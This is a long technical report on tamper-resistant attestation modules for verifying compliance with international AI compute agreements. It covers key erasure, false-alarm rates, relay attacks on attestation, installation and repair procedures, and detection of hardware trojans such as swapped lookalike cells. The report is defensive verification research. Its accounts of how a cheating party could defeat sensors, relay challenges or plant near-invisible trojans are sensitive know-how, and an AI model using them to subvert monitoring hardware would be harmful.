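If the module encrypts the server's network traffic, erasing its keys cuts the server off from the rest of the cluster. This works well when someone tampers with a few servers, but a prover that openly breaks an agreement can replace every module with an ordinary network card to get the cluster working again.

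The designer could instead encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, so that only an intact module can unlock it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the accelerator's firmware or its tuned settings. The main objection, which they also raise, is that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

The objection is stronger for accelerators already in service, because they contain working firmware that the prover may have copied. The manufacturer would have to issue a new version and make the chips reject the old one, which requires rollback protection. If the settings were unique to each chip, one leaked file would unlock only one accelerator, but a leak of the tuning procedure would unlock them all.

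A leaked file is less useful if the accelerator also needs regular permission to keep working. In Petrie's embedded off-switches, each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls with use. Each licence is tied to a new nonce, so an old one can't be reused. An attestation module could be designed to pass on licences only while its enclosure is intact. But the manufacturer must build these circuits into the chip. For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne describe a firmware version, which would need the manufacturer's signature and might still be vulnerable to fault injection.

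The length of the licence determines how long a server can run after its module has failed. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a guarantee processor that blocks the chip unless it receives an update every three months. An attacker could complete a substantial training run in that time. With much shorter licences, a network failure could stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last days, which leaves time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. Losing the keys that sign licences would permanently disable every chip, so Petrie also recommends backing them up in several places.

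### Disabling the accelerator permanently

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that responses to tampering range from erasing secrets to self-destruction. Erasing keys is enough to expose a covert attacker, but a state that openly breaks an agreement cares only about keeping its accelerators working. If opening the enclosures ruins the accelerators, the state has to replace them or develop an attack that reliably avoids triggering the response on thousands of machines. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that destructive responses make physical attacks less rewarding for this reason.

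Every false alarm destroys equipment. A fleet of 12,500 servers at $300,000 each costs $3.75 billion. If 0.1% of the servers suffer a false alarm each year, the operator loses $3.75 million of hardware a year, and at 1% it loses $37.5 million. At the higher rate, false alarms would destroy about 3% of the fleet over three years, which alone exceeds the 1% to 2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept in typical circumstances. With rack-sized enclosures, one false alarm could ruin 72 accelerators.

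Safety and regulation add costs that are harder to estimate. A device that can destroy a chip after someone cuts the power has to store energy, and technicians work close to it. Regulators would probably apply workplace, transport and fire-safety rules, which differ between countries. A method that only disables circuits inside the chip should be easier to approve than one that could injure someone or damage neighbouring equipment. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. That is a good reason to begin with key erasure, because an operator can recover if the device erases keys by mistake.

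### What false alarms cost

The expected number of accidental erasures a year is the number of modules multiplied by the yearly false-alarm rate. The table shows this for 12,500 modules. The 3% rate is for the strictest threshold in the earlier example of a sensor that takes one reading a second. The last column assumes attackers set off five genuine alarms a year.

| False alarms per module per year | Accidental erasures per year | Average interval | Share of alarms that are genuine |
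|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 29 days | 29% |
| 1% | 125 | 3 days | 4% |
| 3% | 375 | 1 day | 1.3% |

Inspectors who find nothing wrong in 24 cases out of 25 may stop looking carefully. Frequent false alarms also make it easier for a cheating prover to hide real tampering. At 125 a year, the total would typically vary by about 11 in either direction, so ten extra erasures would attract little notice. At 12.5 a year, ten extra would nearly double the total.

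Proving a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 module-years without a false alarm, or 88 days of operation by the whole fleet. Even then, false alarms may come in groups, for example when a cooling failure pushes hundreds of modules past their temperature limit. Routine maintenance can also cause them. Entrust's module has its backup batteries in the fan unit, so if the mains power is off, a technician who removes the unit has to fit a replacement within an hour to avoid a tamper alarm.

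### Recovery and sabotage

Commercial modules often respond in stages. Entrust's module stops its cryptographic work, alerts the operator and eventually forces a factory reset. Authorised staff can then use several administrator cards together to recover the keys from stored data. Thales' *tamper events* describes security modules that halt, record the event and wait for a restart. The owner can also require a recovery secret, kept outside the module, before the module resumes work.

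These arrangements suit a bank that owns the module and wants it back in service, but they are unsuitable when the operator is the prover, because the operator could attack the module and then restore the keys. Entrust also lets customers switch off the tamper response, although it advises against this.

An attestation module does not need to recover its old signing key, because it can generate a new one and enrol again after an inspection. Nobody should keep a backup of the old key, since an attacker could steal it. Stored data, however, becomes permanently unreadable without its key. The prover and verifier could each hold part of a recovery secret for that data, so that neither could unlock it alone.

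The module can still respond differently to weak and strong signs of tampering. It might stop signing and request an inspection if the temperature drifts slowly, but it should erase its keys at once if a track is cut. Because the keys survive the milder response, an attacker will try to make an intrusion look like drift. The designer can limit this risk by having the module erase its keys if the readings do not soon return to normal.

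People can also set off the response deliberately. *Provably safe systems* warns that destructive responses could be used to deny service. If a resentful employee damages enclosures, the operator loses time if the modules only erase keys, but loses the accelerators if the modules also disable hardware. Even with the separate tamper circuits that Petrie and colleagues propose, someone who broke into the building's cooling controls could overheat a hall and set off temperature sensors. Designers should therefore have the modules permanently disable hardware only when there are signs of physical entry.

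The prover might deliberately set off hundreds of alarms and blame an accident. An agreement needs a rule for this case, such as keeping the affected servers switched off until inspectors have examined them and enrolled new keys.

### Regular "all well" messages

The prover controls the network cables, so it can easily block a message that reports tampering, but it cannot forge a signed message that reports normal operation. The "all OK" signals that Petrie and Aarne propose rely on this asymmetry. Each signal has to include a fresh nonce from the verifier.

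The verifier has to decide how many consecutive missing messages to tolerate before investigating a module. If 12,500 modules report every hour, they send about 110 million messages a year. If 0.1% of these are lost at random, about 110,000 never arrive, far too many to investigate. Waiting for three consecutive misses would reduce this to about one needless investigation every nine years. Real network failures last longer than one message and would cause more of these, but they usually affect many modules at once, which makes them easier to recognise.

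Waiting for the third miss delays the investigation by up to three hours. That may be long enough to steal a model, but it is short compared with a large training run. The messages also provide some protection when erasure fails, because a module with a stopped clock cannot answer. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to extract the key and start answering with a copy before the third miss. A planned power cut would allow more time, so the verifier should require an inspection or a new key after any long outage. If someone copies a key without disturbing the module, the messages can't expose the theft, because the module continues to report normally.

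## Installing the module and keeping it in service

A prover that has had a server for years could already have added a hidden network link or changed the firmware so that it gives the module false readings. If the installers then seal the server, nobody can search for the alteration later without breaking the seal. The module also records the altered server as normal, so it raises no alarm.

Schemes for commercial clouds can assume that nobody has compromised a machine before it reaches the data centre, as *Proof of Cloud* does (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). A verifier who retrofits a rival's servers can't assume this, and has to inspect them before installing the module.

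### Inspecting the server before sealing it

Inspectors can start by comparing each server's parts and serial numbers with purchase records, which would reveal an extra network card or a missing accelerator. They can then photograph and X-ray the circuit boards and compare the images with the manufacturer's design. They would probably notice an added chip or wire, but not a counterfeit chip that looks like the original.

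To check firmware, inspectors should read the storage chips with their own equipment, since a compromised server can return the expected fingerprint. They can also compare the server's electrical behaviour with that of similar units, for example by measuring impedance or running the same test program on each. Some of the comparison units must come from a source the prover has never controlled, because if the prover altered all its servers in the same way, they will match one another.

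None of these checks can rule out a change inside an advanced chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can dismantle a random sample. If they always recognise an altered chip, dismantling 60 accelerators gives a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects 5% of a large fleet, but only a 6% chance if it affects 0.1%. At the $30,000 per H100 cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the sample would cost $1.8 million. Sampling is little help if one altered chip can leak a whole rack's data.

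The verifier can reduce its reliance on chips it can't inspect by placing simpler hardware around them. A hidden circuit in an accelerator still has to communicate with someone outside, and a module that controls every connection through the enclosure can make that difficult.

The prover may also have copied keys before the inspectors arrived, using attacks like those published in 2025. *TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation reset any information in its processors that someone could later use to forge attestations, and mentions a factory reset for Intel's SGX. An Nvidia accelerator's identity depends on a secret fused into the chip, so a reset would not help if the prover had extracted that secret.

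### Tying the module to the accelerators

A valid signature identifies the module, but the module could be attached to the wrong machine. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that separates "existence checking", which confirms that a genuine security module is answering, from "residence checking", which confirms that the module is inside a particular device. Without the residence check, a dishonest device can forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and return its answer, which is called a cuckoo attack. TEE.fail exploited the same weakness with a borrowed Nvidia report.

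The problem is worse for a removable module. *simTPM* (2019), a design for a movable security module in mobile devices, lists two preferred defences, which are a dedicated hardwired connection or a verifier who already knows the right module's public key. Enrolment gives the verifier this key, which stops the prover from answering with a different module. The prover could still move the enrolled module to another machine and feed it approved measurements.

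The module can verify each accelerator's identity by sending it a nonce and checking the signed reply, and can then include that identity in its own report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an Nvidia accelerator derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects this key to Nvidia. The verifier should record the permanent device identity, because a firmware update can change the attestation key.

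The prover could still relay the nonces. It could move the eight enrolled accelerators to a secret site and put eight others in the server. The server would forward each nonce to the secret site, the enrolled accelerators would sign it, and every certificate would be valid. A module on a PCIe card may also be unable to check the accelerators' identities and read their memory at the same time. Confidential-computing mode blocks the card's access to that memory, but accelerators may sign reports only in that mode. In the procedure that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes, the accelerator is already in that mode when a program in a protected virtual machine checks it.

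Linking more components helps only if the links show that the components are in the same machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the processor's and accelerator's reports together for Nvidia Blackwell servers. Rezabek and colleagues warn that an attacker can combine valid reports from different machines. In their scheme, a protected virtual machine includes a fingerprint of the local security module's public key in its report. They also compare software measurements from both sources, but machines with the same software give the same measurements, so a certified key has to identify the machine. They prove that the scheme resists an attacker who controls the host's software, but assume that nobody tampers with the hardware.

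*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays by having one protected program encrypt a nonce that another must decrypt, using a secret that both can derive only if they run on the same machine. A retrofitted module shares no such secret with an accelerator made years earlier.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so relaying a challenge to accelerators 100 kilometres away adds at least a millisecond to the response time. But if an accelerator's normal response time varies by 50 microseconds, the module can't tell whether a reply came from the server or from a site 5 kilometres away. Timing may therefore show that the accelerators are in the right region without confirming that they are in the server.

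*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory access timing to identify individual accelerators. This method needs no manufacturer's key, which could help with older or consumer chips. However, a prover who controls the software might try to imitate another chip's delays, and the module would have to allow for timing changes with temperature and age.

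**Position in the data path.** If all the server's work passes through the module, the prover can't pass the check by forwarding only a short signed message. A relay would also have to carry the work, and at an H100's full PCIe speed that is more than a single network card can handle. The prover could instead leave the accelerators in place and send them undeclared work through another connection.

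Sealing the module, the accelerators and the wiring between them in one enclosure prevents the prover from swapping accelerators or adding a connection unnoticed. This is the strongest of the four methods for a retrofit, but it depends on what the installers sealed inside. Certificates are still useful because they let inspectors check the accelerators' identities just before and after sealing.

### Installing a module in one server

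The following sequence is a possible procedure for a server with eight accelerators. The prover's technician handles the equipment and the verifier's inspector watches.

| Step | What happens | Who must be present | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Custody of parts | The parties open a store that needs a key from each, and take out the module and enclosure | Technician and inspector | A broken seal, or a serial number missing from the log |
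| 2. Joint inspection | They switch off the server and check its parts, boards, firmware and electrical behaviour | Technician and inspector | An extra component, an unexplained wire or unfamiliar firmware |
| 3. Fitting | The technician connects the module, which asks every accelerator for its identity | Technician and inspector | Anything other than the eight expected identities |
| 4. Sealing | The technician closes the enclosure, each party adds its own seal, and the module records its sensor readings | Technician and inspector | Readings far from those of other units |
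| 5. Enrolment | The module creates its signing key, and both parties record the public key, accelerator identities, firmware fingerprints and seal photographs | Technician and inspector | A challenge that fails once the network cables are unplugged |
| 6. Trial period | The server does ordinary work for 30 days | Technician on site; inspector remotely, then in person at the end | Alarms, missed messages or drifting readings |
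| 7. Entry in the register | Both parties sign the server's entry | An authorised official from each party | A key or accelerator that already appears under another server |

The prover has its own reasons to attend the installation, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that added devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The paper suggests that the prover scan the devices and oversee their manufacture and assembly, which includes examining the module's chips. It notes that in nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives stay with inspectors at all times.

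The module creates its key only after sealing, so there is no key to copy while the enclosure is open. The inspector can then test for a relay by unplugging the network cables, connecting a terminal directly to the module and repeating the challenge. If the accelerators' replies were coming from another site, they should stop. A hidden radio link could still carry them, so the inspector should run the test inside a shielded room or tent.

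The tamper response has to be active during the trial, because otherwise the prover could tamper with the server for a month without triggering it. The trial can reveal a loose sensor or an overheating module, but it is too short to establish the long-term false-alarm rate.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of attestation keys, with the issuer and date of each, so that verifiers can look for duplicates that would indicate copied identities. If the register also listed accelerator identities, verifiers could spot a chip that the prover had enrolled at two sites. But certificates can disclose a machine's region, which may be unacceptable for military computers. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show that a machine's certificate belongs to an approved group without revealing the certificate.

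If installation takes two inspectors four hours per server, a fleet of 12,500 servers needs 100,000 inspector-hours, or about 50 inspectors working for a year. After that, inspectors would return mainly for repairs and checks.

### Ageing sensors, batteries and firmware

As materials age, the module's sensor readings drift from the values recorded at enrolment. The module can update its reference automatically, but the parties should limit the total adjustment so that an attacker can't hide a large change as a series of small ones. In the earlier example, the module raised an alarm when a reading was 6 standard deviations from normal. If the module can move its reference by at most 2 standard deviations, an attacker can't hide a shift of more than about 8 from the original value. Any further adjustment should require an inspection. Someone should also visit any server that drifts while similar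 servers in the same hall stay steady.

With batteries that last three years, a fleet of 12,500 modules needs about 80 replacements a week. Petrie and Aarne allow for a battery outside the enclosure, which a technician could replace without breaking the seal. The module would then need a small internal power reserve to keep its sensors running during the replacement. It would also need protection against attackers disturbing its voltage through the external battery connection.

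A firmware update can do as much damage as opening the box, since malicious firmware could reveal the module's signing key. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The module checks each signature and counts each party once. With *k* = 4 and *n* = 5, an attacker would need four of the parties' signing keys, and any two parties could block an update by refusing to sign.

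With two rival states and a neutral body, requiring two signatures (*k* = 2) would let one state and the neutral body override the other state. Requiring all three signatures prevents this but lets any one party block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for a complete update and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within agreed limits. An update can change the voting rules, so the parties should apply the strictest threshold to any update that does.

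If the module only signs reports, the operator can choose when to update, because each report can include the firmware version and the verifier can reject old ones. If the module also restricts the accelerators, the operator might avoid new rules by never installing the updates that contain them. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each operating licence specify a minimum version. They also consider a permanent fallback version, which would guarantee the owner some use of the accelerators whatever the other parties decide. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

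Deriving the attestation key partly from the firmware, as Nvidia does, gives further protection because altered firmware produces a different key. The verifier would have to accept a new key after every legitimate update. It would also have to approve new fingerprints whenever the operator updated the host server's own firmware, preferably before the update was installed, so that the server did not fail its next check.

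### Repair, resealing and retirement

At the illustrative failure rates used earlier, about a third of eight-accelerator servers must be opened each year. For 12,500 servers, that is about 4,250 openings a year, or 17 every working day.

Each repair visit is an opportunity to tamper. The technician has permission to open the server, use tools and bring in new parts, so the module can't treat any of this as an attack. After the repair, the module records new reference readings, which include anything the technician changed. A prover could deliberately break a component to create a reason for the visit.

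The safest approach is to treat resealing as a new installation. The module erases its signing key before the technician opens the enclosure. The replacement part comes from the jointly controlled store, and the inspector compares the boards with the photographs from the original inspection. The parties then fit new seals, enrol a new key and update the list of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne recommend developing such maintenance procedures and having a red team test the complete system, including its enclosure.

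As with random inspections, even imperfect supervision of repairs can deter large-scale tampering. But if the prover has found an alteration that inspectors can't see at all, every altered server will pass inspection.

Parts leaving the building need as much attention as parts arriving. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with a 5% yearly failure rate, the prover can remove 5,000 a year as faulty. If some still work, the prover could assemble them into a secret cluster. The inspector should therefore test each removed accelerator, or both parties should watch it being destroyed on site, which also protects any data left in it.

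The same rules apply when a server is retired. The module should erase its keys, and the register should keep the old entry, marked as retired, so that the verifier will know something is wrong if the same key or accelerator appears again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and suggests that inspectors might be able to confirm the locations and owners of many existing chips retrospectively.

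### Sharing the work with seals, guards and cameras

Physical inspection is possible now, but Ansari points out that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. A module can answer challenges every hour, but it can't detect who is standing beside the server or what happens while it is switched off for repair. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. They argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

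Security measures can cover one another's gaps. If someone opens a server, the access log should record who entered the hall, a camera should show which rack they approached, the module should stop signing, and an inspector should later find a broken seal. Guards might stop the intruder before this evidence is needed. To hide the intrusion, the prover would have to defeat the module and the seal, and alter the log and the video so that they agree.

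The cameras, log and guards are effective only if no single party controls all three. If the prover's staff run them all, one order from management could disable them. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each monitoring device its own root of trust, which would force an attacker to compromise several devices separately. The verifier could also require each camera to sign its video, and both parties could post guards at the entrances.

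In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending attestation from individual devices to the whole data centre. The system would cover processors, accelerators and network chips, as well as tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and door controls whose operation they can verify. Cloud companies might install such a system for commercial reasons, because it would let customers and regulators check their security claims. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a similar system for computers on an owner's premises, in which a trusted authority would combine attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records.

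The cameras create risks for the prover, because they could record screens, documents or the faces of staff at a secret site. Pointing them at doors and the outside of enclosures would avoid much of this risk. Harack and colleagues also favour sensors that detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute.

Ansari cites a framework by Brundage and others whose highest level of assurance combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive tests of samples and continuous monitoring. Brundage and others considered that level not yet feasible. Aarne argues that many of the necessary technologies exist, but that governments can't require them or write them into agreements without precise standards. Until those standards exist, the parties themselves would have to negotiate details such as camera positions and the format of access logs, perhaps separately for each site.

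## Checking that the module itself can be trusted

Both parties to an agreement have reasons to distrust the module. The verifier may fear that it will sign false reports for the prover or leak its key, while the prover may fear that it will copy model weights for the verifier or shut servers down on the verifier's command. Reassuring both at once is hard because a module with more access to the server can check more claims but could also be used to steal more data.

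The module can't dispel either fear by attesting to itself, because its own chip calculates the firmware fingerprint it reports. A compromised chip could run any program, report the approved fingerprint and sign the report with a valid key. The parties therefore need evidence from outside the module about its design, its manufacture and the finished device.

A dispute over Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, shows how hard it is to settle such a suspicion by argument. In July 2025, after some US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The regulator published no technical evidence, but Nvidia had no practical way to prove that such a complex chip had no hidden function. An attestation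 module would probably attract even more suspicion, since its stated purpose is to report on servers to outsiders.

### Secrecy about the defences

Companies that make tamper-resistant hardware usually keep the details secret, because an attacker who knows where the sensors are can look for a way around them. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, accepts that obscurity slows attackers down. Companies may also need secrecy for certification. Laboratories usually evaluate secure hardware against a standard called Common Criteria, and at its higher levels a developer has to show that it keeps the design confidential.

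If rival states rely on a module whose design is secret, the state that supplied it knows its weak points, while the other has to take its defences on trust. The prover can also study the modules in its own building for years, so the design would probably not stay secret. It is safer to let both states see the whole design and to rely only on secrets that differ in every unit, such as the signing key and the exact capacitances of a PUF enclosure. Learning one unit's secrets would then not help an attacker defeat the others.

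A little secrecy may still help the verifier. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests telling the prover the minimum sensitivity of the verifier's sensors but not how much better they might be, so that a cheater would have to guess. The prover would still need to examine the sensors to make sure that they do nothing else.

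### Open designs and reproducible firmware

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and countermeasures from chip design to manufacture and finds that no technique gives enough protection alone. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the attacks in that survey include malicious circuits in components that designers license from other companies, and the substitution of a different chip inside the package. A software update cannot remove such a circuit or replace a substituted chip.

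Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks by neutral authorities, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. A module's security chip would belong in the strictest tier because every report depends on it, and it is small enough to make strict checks practical.

The checks should start with the design, since *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, places the risk of hardware trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in code. Software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a drawing of every layer the factory will print. If the designers publish the code, both parties can search it for backdoors and mistakes. They also need to know that the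 layout matches the code, but layouts are rarely public because they contain building blocks that the factory owns and supplies under confidentiality agreements.

Flashbots found openly published building blocks only for processes with features of 130 nanometres or larger. The same chip can be about 20 times as expensive on a 130-nanometre process as on a 28-nanometre one, and 5 to 10 times worse in power use or speed. This might be acceptable for a module that only signs short reports. Larger features are easier for inspectors to examine but also easier for attackers to probe and edit, so an older process makes the enclosure more important.

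Partial openness is a more practical starting point. OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, publishes its code but not its full layout. Flashbots suggests that a factory could show the confidential files to a committee, which would check that the layout follows from the public netlist and that images of the finished chip match the layout. One honest member would be enough to expose a mismatch. If rival states each nominated their own experts, each state would have a member it trusted. But the factory would have to agree, and Flashbots warns that leading manufacturers might refuse to work with a design team that let others image its chips.

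Firmware is easier to check than silicon if its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools insert details such as the time or a folder name. Once the developers have removed these differences, the prover and verifier can each compile the code on their own computers and compare the files' fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, the parties record that fingerprint as the approved one.

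A matching result does not rule out a compiler that inserts the same backdoor on both computers. The parties can guard against this by rebuilding the compiler with a second, independent one and checking the result. They also have to read the module's storage chip with their own equipment to confirm that it contains the approved file. That doesn't work for code built permanently into the security chip, such as the first instructions it runs at startup, so inspectors have to examine the chip itself to check that code.

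### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most informative public test of chip inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team created discrepancies between the chips and their design files, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what or where they were.

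Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the design files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that this produces the same kind of mismatch as a factory changing the chip. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, all involving standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation. Four of the changes replaced a working cell in the files with filler, and the other six replaced one with a different working cell.

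The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer of circuits was visible. It then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope, joined them and aligned them with the design file. To find added cells, an algorithm searched areas that should have contained only filler for vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of a cell of the same type.

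| Chip generation | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unaltered cells flagged | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. It also flagged 517 unaltered cells out of about 3.4 million. Dust or debris caused 161 of these false positives, and a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The missed changes are the more serious problem, because a person could examine a few hundred flagged cells by hand.

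The imaged areas were only about 1 to 2 square millimetres. An H100 is about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the rate for the 28-nanometre chip would need about three and a half years to image it, even without allowing for its much finer features. The method is therefore far more practical for a small security chip than for an accelerator.

Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original design was trustworthy. Imaging can show that the factory made what the designers drew, but not whether the designers included a backdoor.

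### Different cells that look the same

The red team chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for changes that are hard to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) went back to the published images to find out which cells such an attacker could swap, and whether the missed changes would have been visible with better microscopes or some cells look alike.

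They averaged the images of up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias in every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match, so a pair with 12 matches out of 16 scores 0.75. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations but 0.50 at 28 nanometres.

On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had some pairs that were nearly identical. Most of the very similar pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal unchanged and one that reverses it. Sharper images would not distinguish cells with identical patterns, although a different kind of imaging might.

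A few of these swaps can defeat a processor's security. Dorschel and colleagues prepared layouts for Ibex, an open-source processor used in OpenTitan. By swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, they made the check on a program's privileges always succeed. Any program could then read protected memory, which in an attestation module could include the signing key. The team did not manufacture the altered chips. A test that tried to read protected memory would expose this trojan. A version that stayed inactive until it received a secret trigger would be much harder to find by testing, but would need more altered cells.

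Designers can remedy this before manufacture by avoiding any cell that has a lookalike. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would not resemble any cell that belongs in the design. For the 28-nanometre processor, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%.

Dorschel and colleagues also built a better detector, which checks whether a cell looks more like some other type than the one in the design file. On the original test it found every change, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. A designer who chose cells carefully and used this detector could make simple swaps very risky for an attacker.

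More subtle trojans would remain. A factory could alter the dopants, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves, without moving any cell or wire. Special electron-microscope methods can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

### Checks that leave the chip intact

Inspectors can examine every module if the check doesn't destroy it. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip, but the most precise methods need a particle accelerator the size of a building. Flashbots considers infrared imaging more practical. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show roughly where the circuits are and how densely they are packed, but not the wiring in the upper layers.

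Infrared imaging should therefore reveal large additions. Flashbots points out that a trojan triggered by a particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 logic gates just to recognise that number, which may be enough to see. Swapping two cells adds no gates, so an infrared image would probably miss it.

The camera also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which a tamper mesh or resin would block. Inspectors would have to image the chip before it was sealed into the module, and both parties would have to guard it between imaging and sealing. A later inspector could check the seal but would have to trust the earlier images.

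Inspectors can use electrical comparisons on a sealed module, as they can on the host servers. The module's power use, radio emissions and response times together form an electrical fingerprint. Comparing these fingerprints is a good way to find a chip that someone has replaced with a completely different design. It can also find a trojan that is always active, such as one that continuously leaks data through the chip's power consumption.

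A small, inactive trojan is much harder to find this way. Three altered cells make up about 0.0002% of the cells in the 28-nanometre test chip, while ordinary manufacturing differences can change a chip's power use by several percent. As with the host servers, comparing units also cannot reveal an alteration present in all of them. Because electrical tests are cheap, Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them routinely alongside imaging, but not in place of it.

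No image or measurement can show whether somebody has kept a copy of the key. A factory that loads a key into each chip can keep a copy, which is another reason for the module to create its own key after sealing. Inspectors can sample the module's random number generator and check for obvious patterns, but whoever designed a malicious generator may still be able to predict numbers that look random to the inspectors.

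### Supervised manufacture

The parties can also send observers to the factory to compare the fingerprint of the layout file the factory received with the one both parties approved, follow the silicon wafers through production, and lock up the finished chips under joint control. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the files could swap cells without help from the rest of the factory. Restricting access and keeping a signed log of changes would make such a swap much harder.

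*Silicon Provenance*, from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, proposes digital signatures that link the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished chip. Such records can help investigators trace a suspicious chip to a particular batch, but they can't confirm that a machine did what its log records. Observers on the production line can't see the dopants going into the silicon, and manufacturers may resist having foreign specialists there because they want to protect their methods from competitors.

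Designers can try to make a layout harder to alter. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest that tested such defences on a 7-nanometre process. Four blue teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to leave no opening for a trojan, and a red team of three experts tried to insert one. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the red team could exploit.

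### What a sample can show

To image a chip with an electron microscope, inspectors have to destroy it. They can therefore never use this method on a module that will go into service, and have to judge the installed modules by the ones they took apart. The formula used earlier for random inspections applies here too. If a fraction *f* of the modules contains an alteration, inspectors recognise an altered module with probability *d*, and they dismantle *n* modules chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

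*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

Suppose someone has altered 1% of the modules in a large batch and inspectors always recognise an altered chip. Each module they pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the probability that *n* modules are all clean is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips, *fd* is 0.005 and the required sample doubles to 598 modules.

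| Altered modules | Chance of recognising one | Modules dismantled | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | About 30,000 | 95% |

A clean sample of 299 would give the parties good grounds to believe fewer than 1% of the modules were altered. In a batch of 10,000, nearly 100 modules could still be altered, and the sample can't show whether any particular module is one of them. The formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample. If a batch of 10,000 contained a single altered module, inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 modules to have a 95% chance of finding it.

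As with inspections of installed servers, sampling is much more likely to expose large-scale cheating than to find a single altered unit. It therefore helps the verifier more than the prover, who may fear one spying module in the server that holds its best model.

At 36 hours of microscope time per chip, the rate for the 28-nanometre test, 299 chips would take one microscope about 15 months of continuous work. Ten microscopes could finish in about 45 days. This would be expensive but feasible for two governments.

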